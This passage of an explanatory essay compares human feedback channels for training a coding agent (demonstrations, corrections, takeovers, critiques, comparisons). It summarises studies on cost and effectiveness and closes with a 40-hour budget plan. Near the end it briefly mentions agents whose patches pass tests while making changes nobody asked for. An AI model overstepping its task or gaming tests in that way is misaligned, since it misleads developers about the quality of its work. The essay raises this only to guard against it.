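and stops when even the best question scores below zero. They prove that this is the best time to stop, on average, for a robot that picks its questions this way. The difficulty is putting information and human time on one scale. A developer could decide that an hour of feedback must raise the success rate by at least one point. If the last five hours raised it from 70% to 72%, they would stop. On 100 bugs, a two-point gain could easily be noise, but running each bug several times reduces the noise and takes only computing time.

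### Why equal numbers of examples mislead

Many studies give each channel the same number of examples. With the invented times for the date bug, 12 examples would take 10 hours as demonstrations, 4 hours as corrections, 23 hours as takeovers and just over 3 hours as critiques. If takeovers then trained the best agent, this could be because they used seven times as much human time as critiques. A pilot of four hours per channel would compare 12 corrections with 15 critiques, four or five demonstrations and two takeovers.

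In each of ten simulated environments, Metz and colleagues used the same number of examples, 10,000, for each of six feedback types. The types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of description, one scoring and the other comparing typical combinations of situation and action. The researchers trained a reward model on each type, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise the predicted reward.

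No type of feedback did best on every task. The two kinds of description generally did best, but demonstrations beat them on a simulated swimming robot. A rating summed up as many as 50 steps in one number, while a correction replaced all those steps with an expert's, so 10,000 corrections would take real people far more work than 10,000 ratings. Descriptions would be hard to collect because someone would have to score thousands of abstract combinations of joint angles and movements.

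The study also shows why a pilot should test the trained agent as well as its reward model. For a simulated humanoid, the learned rewards matched the true reward poorly, yet policies trained on them performed almost as well as the expert. For a four-legged robot, the learned rewards matched closely, but the policies performed clearly worse than the expert.

Averaging the six reward models gave mixed results. The average did as well as the best single feedback type on one robot, but no better than a typical one on another. In a preliminary experiment on one robot, where corrections were the weakest type, combining any two of the other types worked better than using either alone. Adding a weak type can therefore cancel the benefit of combining good ones. The feedback was simulated, so the results may differ for real people.

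### Four ways to correct a description

*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) used feedback from human participants. They watched short video clips, each with a one-sentence description that was wrong in half of the cases. Each person used one feedback method throughout and had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips. The researchers recruited 149 people and excluded 13 whose feedback was too poor.

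Yes/no answers were quickest, and marking the wrong words took longer. Replacing the wrong words and writing freely took longest, with no clear overall difference between them. (The paper adjusts its times for the length of the clip and the description, so they don't translate into minutes per review.)

The researchers then fine-tuned two video models on the feedback to judge whether a description was accurate. They used 80 clips for training and 10 for testing.

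| Feedback | People | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 35 | 80% | 65% |
| Marking the wrong words | 31 | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing the wrong words | 35 | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 35 | 90% | 75% |

Free-text feedback gave the best results with both models, followed by word replacement. Yes/no answers did almost as well as word replacement and took much less effort. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and gave no better results. This ranking is only suggestive, because with 10 test clips, a single clip changes the score by 10 points. The models also received the reviewer's feedback as input, so they may have learned partly to rely on the reviewer's verdict instead of judging the video.

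This comparison also held the number of clips constant. In the time it takes to rewrite one description, a person could answer yes or no about several clips, and the study doesn't show how well a model would do with those extra answers.

Free text had the highest quality of the four methods for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it fell below both marking and replacing words. People were also writing faster by then. A ten-minute trial would have missed this, so pilot sessions should last as long as the real ones will. The participants were mostly students earning extra credit, and a developer who will use the agent may stay careful for longer.

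Shahriari and colleagues also tested whether a language model could turn briefer feedback into full sentences. Expanding word replacements this way raised Video-LLaVA from 68% to 82%. Expanding yes/no answers lowered Video-LLaVA from 65% to 26%, because the language model had to invent what was wrong. If a developer writes only "wrong file", a model is unlikely to turn that into a useful critique unless it can inspect the project and find the reason itself.

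### Checking a model before it replaces a person

A pilot can also compare a person's feedback with the same kind of feedback from a much cheaper model. In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) measured how often language models gave the right feedback in games, simulated households and a robot task. The table shows results from two of the games. In the first, an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. In the second, it gathers materials and crafts tools to find a diamond, choosing from 201 possible actions. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and DeepSeek R1 is a much larger one that reasons before answering.

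| Feedback | Door game, Llama 3.1 8B | Door game, R1 | Crafting game, Llama 3.1 8B | Crafting game, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action right? | 78% | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| Which of two actions is better? | 66% | 98% | 51% | 89% |
| What is the right action? | 44% | 99% | 58% | 78% |

Judging looks easier than supplying the action, particularly for the small model, but the rows have different baselines. The door game has five actions, so if only one is right in each situation, a model that always answered "wrong" would score 80% on the first question, slightly more than the small model did. Li and Zhong found that small models were biased towards calling actions wrong, which is another reason to count errors on good and bad actions separately.

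On a robot arm, the same text models almost never named the right movement and judged movements with about chance accuracy. Models that saw a camera image were better at choosing between two movements, with up to 82% correct, but still couldn't name the right one. Current models are far more capable than these, so the percentages matter less than the method. A developer can test a model before using it as the expert by having it label turns that a person has already corrected.

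### Why demonstrations usually come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking comparison questions gives a robot at least as much information as the reverse order. In their model, a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, because the person doesn't adapt it to what the robot already knows. Questions are more informative after demonstrations, because the robot can ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. This reasoning doesn't apply to demonstrations that a learner requests after discovering a gap in its knowledge, which may be more useful later.

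Demonstrations also help the learner reach situations that are worth asking a person about. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained agents to imitate recorded play in nine video games, then improved them with up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting under two seconds. Starting with demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play almost never earns a reward, comparisons alone led to no progress. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, helped a lot. The exception was the racing game *Enduro*, where the demonstrator played badly and the demonstrations did harm. A program that knew the true score answered most of the comparisons, so the saving in human time was partly calculated rather than observed.

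*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combined three kinds of feedback on a robot arm. Its method learns a reward that scores what the person did higher than slightly altered versions of it. In simulation, the robot learned better from two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings than from six pieces of feedback of any one or two kinds. Fifteen people, five on each of three tasks, then compared the method with three other learning methods on a real arm. The combined method came closest to the intended movement on average, but its lead over the simplest alternative was clear on only one task.

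Teaching the robot took about 10 minutes with the combined method and more than 15 with two of the others, but the extra time was computing time. The methods in the user study differed in how they learned as well as in their mix of feedback, so the simulation is better evidence that mixing feedback types helped.

### Demonstrations, then corrections

Li and Zhang worked out the mathematics of starting with demonstrations and then correcting single steps. Their method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with any demonstration. It then continues like STAGGER, with one label per run. If a demonstrated step costs 1 and a label costs C, the total cost is

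T · (number of demonstrations) + C · (number of labels).

Leaving out constants, they prove that the reward falls short of the expert's by no more than the smaller of

R · ln B̃ / (number of demonstrations) and μ · T · ln B′ / (number of labels).

B′ is the number of candidates that survive the demonstrations. If 1,000 of a million candidates survive, ln B′ is half of ln B, so the same guarantee needs half as many labels. B̃ is the number of policies one can build by choosing a candidate at each step, possibly a different one each time. It can be much larger than B, which makes the first bound looser than the one for ordinary cloning, though Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove the difference.

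This guarantee means the hybrid shouldn't do much worse than either source alone. To show that it can do much better, Li and Zhang extend their cliff-edge example, where any wrong step is fatal. In the extended version, even the expert occasionally drifts off the edge onto a safe slope and climbs straight back. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, where an agent that doesn't know the way out stays until the run ends.

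With demonstrations alone, the clone has to learn the right action almost everywhere on the slope, and the demonstrations don't show how to leave the rest area because the expert never enters it. With corrections alone, early policies keep falling off the cliff before they reach anything new. The hybrid learns how to act near the edge from a few demonstrations, then enters the rest area and needs one label to learn the way out.

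Suppose there are 1,000 situations, each run has 100 steps, and one label takes as much effort as 10 demonstrated steps. Again ignoring constants, the hybrid matches the expert with the effort of about 1,000 demonstrated steps. Demonstrations alone would still fall far short after the effort of 100,000 steps, and corrections alone after that of a million.

The hybrid still needs enough demonstrations. In a simulation with 200 situations on the edge, it learned much faster than either source alone when it started with 800 demonstrated steps (eight full runs). With only 200 steps, it had to learn much of the edge by falling off. For the coding agent, the edge is like the normal course of a fix, and the rest area is like a project with a wrong edit in it. The comparison is imperfect because few mistakes in a disposable copy of a project are fatal.

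On the four simulated robots from the earlier tests, Li and Zhang spent an eighth, a quarter or half of the budget on demonstrations and the rest on corrections. When a label cost the same as a demonstrated step, the mix did about as well as corrections alone. When a label cost twice as much, a suitable mix did better than either source alone, but a developer wouldn't know beforehand which mix to use. For coding agents, the best evidence is Lauffer and colleagues' result that expert takeovers mixed with demonstrations beat demonstrations alone.

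### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to split a budget between demonstrations and preference comparisons for language models. In more than 1,000 training runs, they fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarization, helpful answers, following precise instructions and school mathematics. They trained each model first on the demonstrations and then, using DPO, on the comparisons.

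With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With more examples, devoting a larger share to comparisons improved results. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, whereas the preferred answers worked through the problem in steps. Because DPO keeps a model close to its starting point, the model was slow to adopt this step-by-step format. Using under 10% of the budget for demonstrations fixed this and improved mathematics results by 15% to 20%. A current coding agent already knows how to search files and run tests, so it probably needs demonstrations only for conventions it has never seen.

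These results count each demonstration and each comparison as one example. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the analysis with demonstrations costing from ten times as much as a comparison to a fifth as much. It was still best to spend most of a large budget on comparisons unless demonstrations were much cheaper. Their own cost ratio was close to 2 to 1, but they paid a language model for short answers, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of an expert's time.

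For the coding agent, 40 hours would yield at most 150 critiques or 48 demonstrations, far below the threshold of 1,000. This favours feedback that gives the agent something to copy, whether a demonstration, a corrected command or a patch revised after a critique. The threshold may not apply here, though, because 48 demonstrations contain 1,440 turns, and turns may be the fairer unit to count.

### Spending 40 hours

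The plan below uses the invented times from the date bug example and its assumption that the agent already succeeds in two runs out of three. The developer should expect to change the plan.

| Stage | Hours | What the time buys |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test | 4 | 100 old bugs, checked at about 2.4 minutes each |
| First demonstrations | 5 | 6 demonstrations |
| Pilot | 12 | 4 hours each of demonstrations (4 or 5), corrections (12) and critiques (15) |
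| Main collection | 14 | 42 corrections, 52 critiques or 16 demonstrations |
| Final check | 5 | A close review of 42 patches that passed their tests |

Four hours is enough to build the test only if the project's old bugs come with automatic tests. If the developer has to write them, this stage could take 10 hours, and the extra time should come from the main collection. Without tests, the developer can't tell whether any of the other stages worked.

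The first demonstrations should cover the kinds of bug that the agent never fixes. If the agent fails within the first few turns of most runs, or ignores the project's conventions throughout, the developer should double the number of demonstrations. If it usually starts well and fails only after a mistake of its own, two or three demonstrations are enough.

The pilot plan leaves out takeovers because four hours is only enough time for two. If somebody has to watch the agent anyway, each takeover adds 25 minutes, so four hours is enough for nine.

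A pilot this small will probably not show which channel trains the best agent, but it will show how long each kind of feedback really takes, which can be just as useful. If a correction takes 35 minutes instead of 20, it uses the time of 21 demonstrated turns instead of 12. Corrections then have the better guarantee only if a wrong command lowers the chance of a fix by less than about 5 percentage points, instead of 8. If two people often disagree about which turn was wrong, the developer should drop corrections and spend the hours left for them on critiques.

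The developer can also use the 12 corrections to test a model expert. If a strong model suggests an acceptable command for 11 of them, its true rate of acceptable suggestions could still be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. That is good enough to let it propose labels in the main stage while the developer checks each one, but not to let it work alone.

**Main collection.** All the usable feedback from the pilot goes into training, including feedback from the losing channels. The developer then spends seven hours on the most promising channel, retrains, and looks at which test bugs the agent still fails to fix. If the agent has improved when starting from the bug report but not when starting from the 40 faulty starting points, the other seven hours should go to corrections. If it recovers well but its patches pass the tests while changing things nobody asked for, those hours are better spent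 on critiques. If nothing has improved, the developer should check the training procedure before collecting more.

Somebody who gave none of the feedback should do the final check of the 42 patches, because the developer may have taught the agent their own blind spots. If more than a few patches have faults that the tests missed, the measured gains are unreliable. The developer should then spend the next hours improving the tests before reassessing which channel worked best in the pilot.
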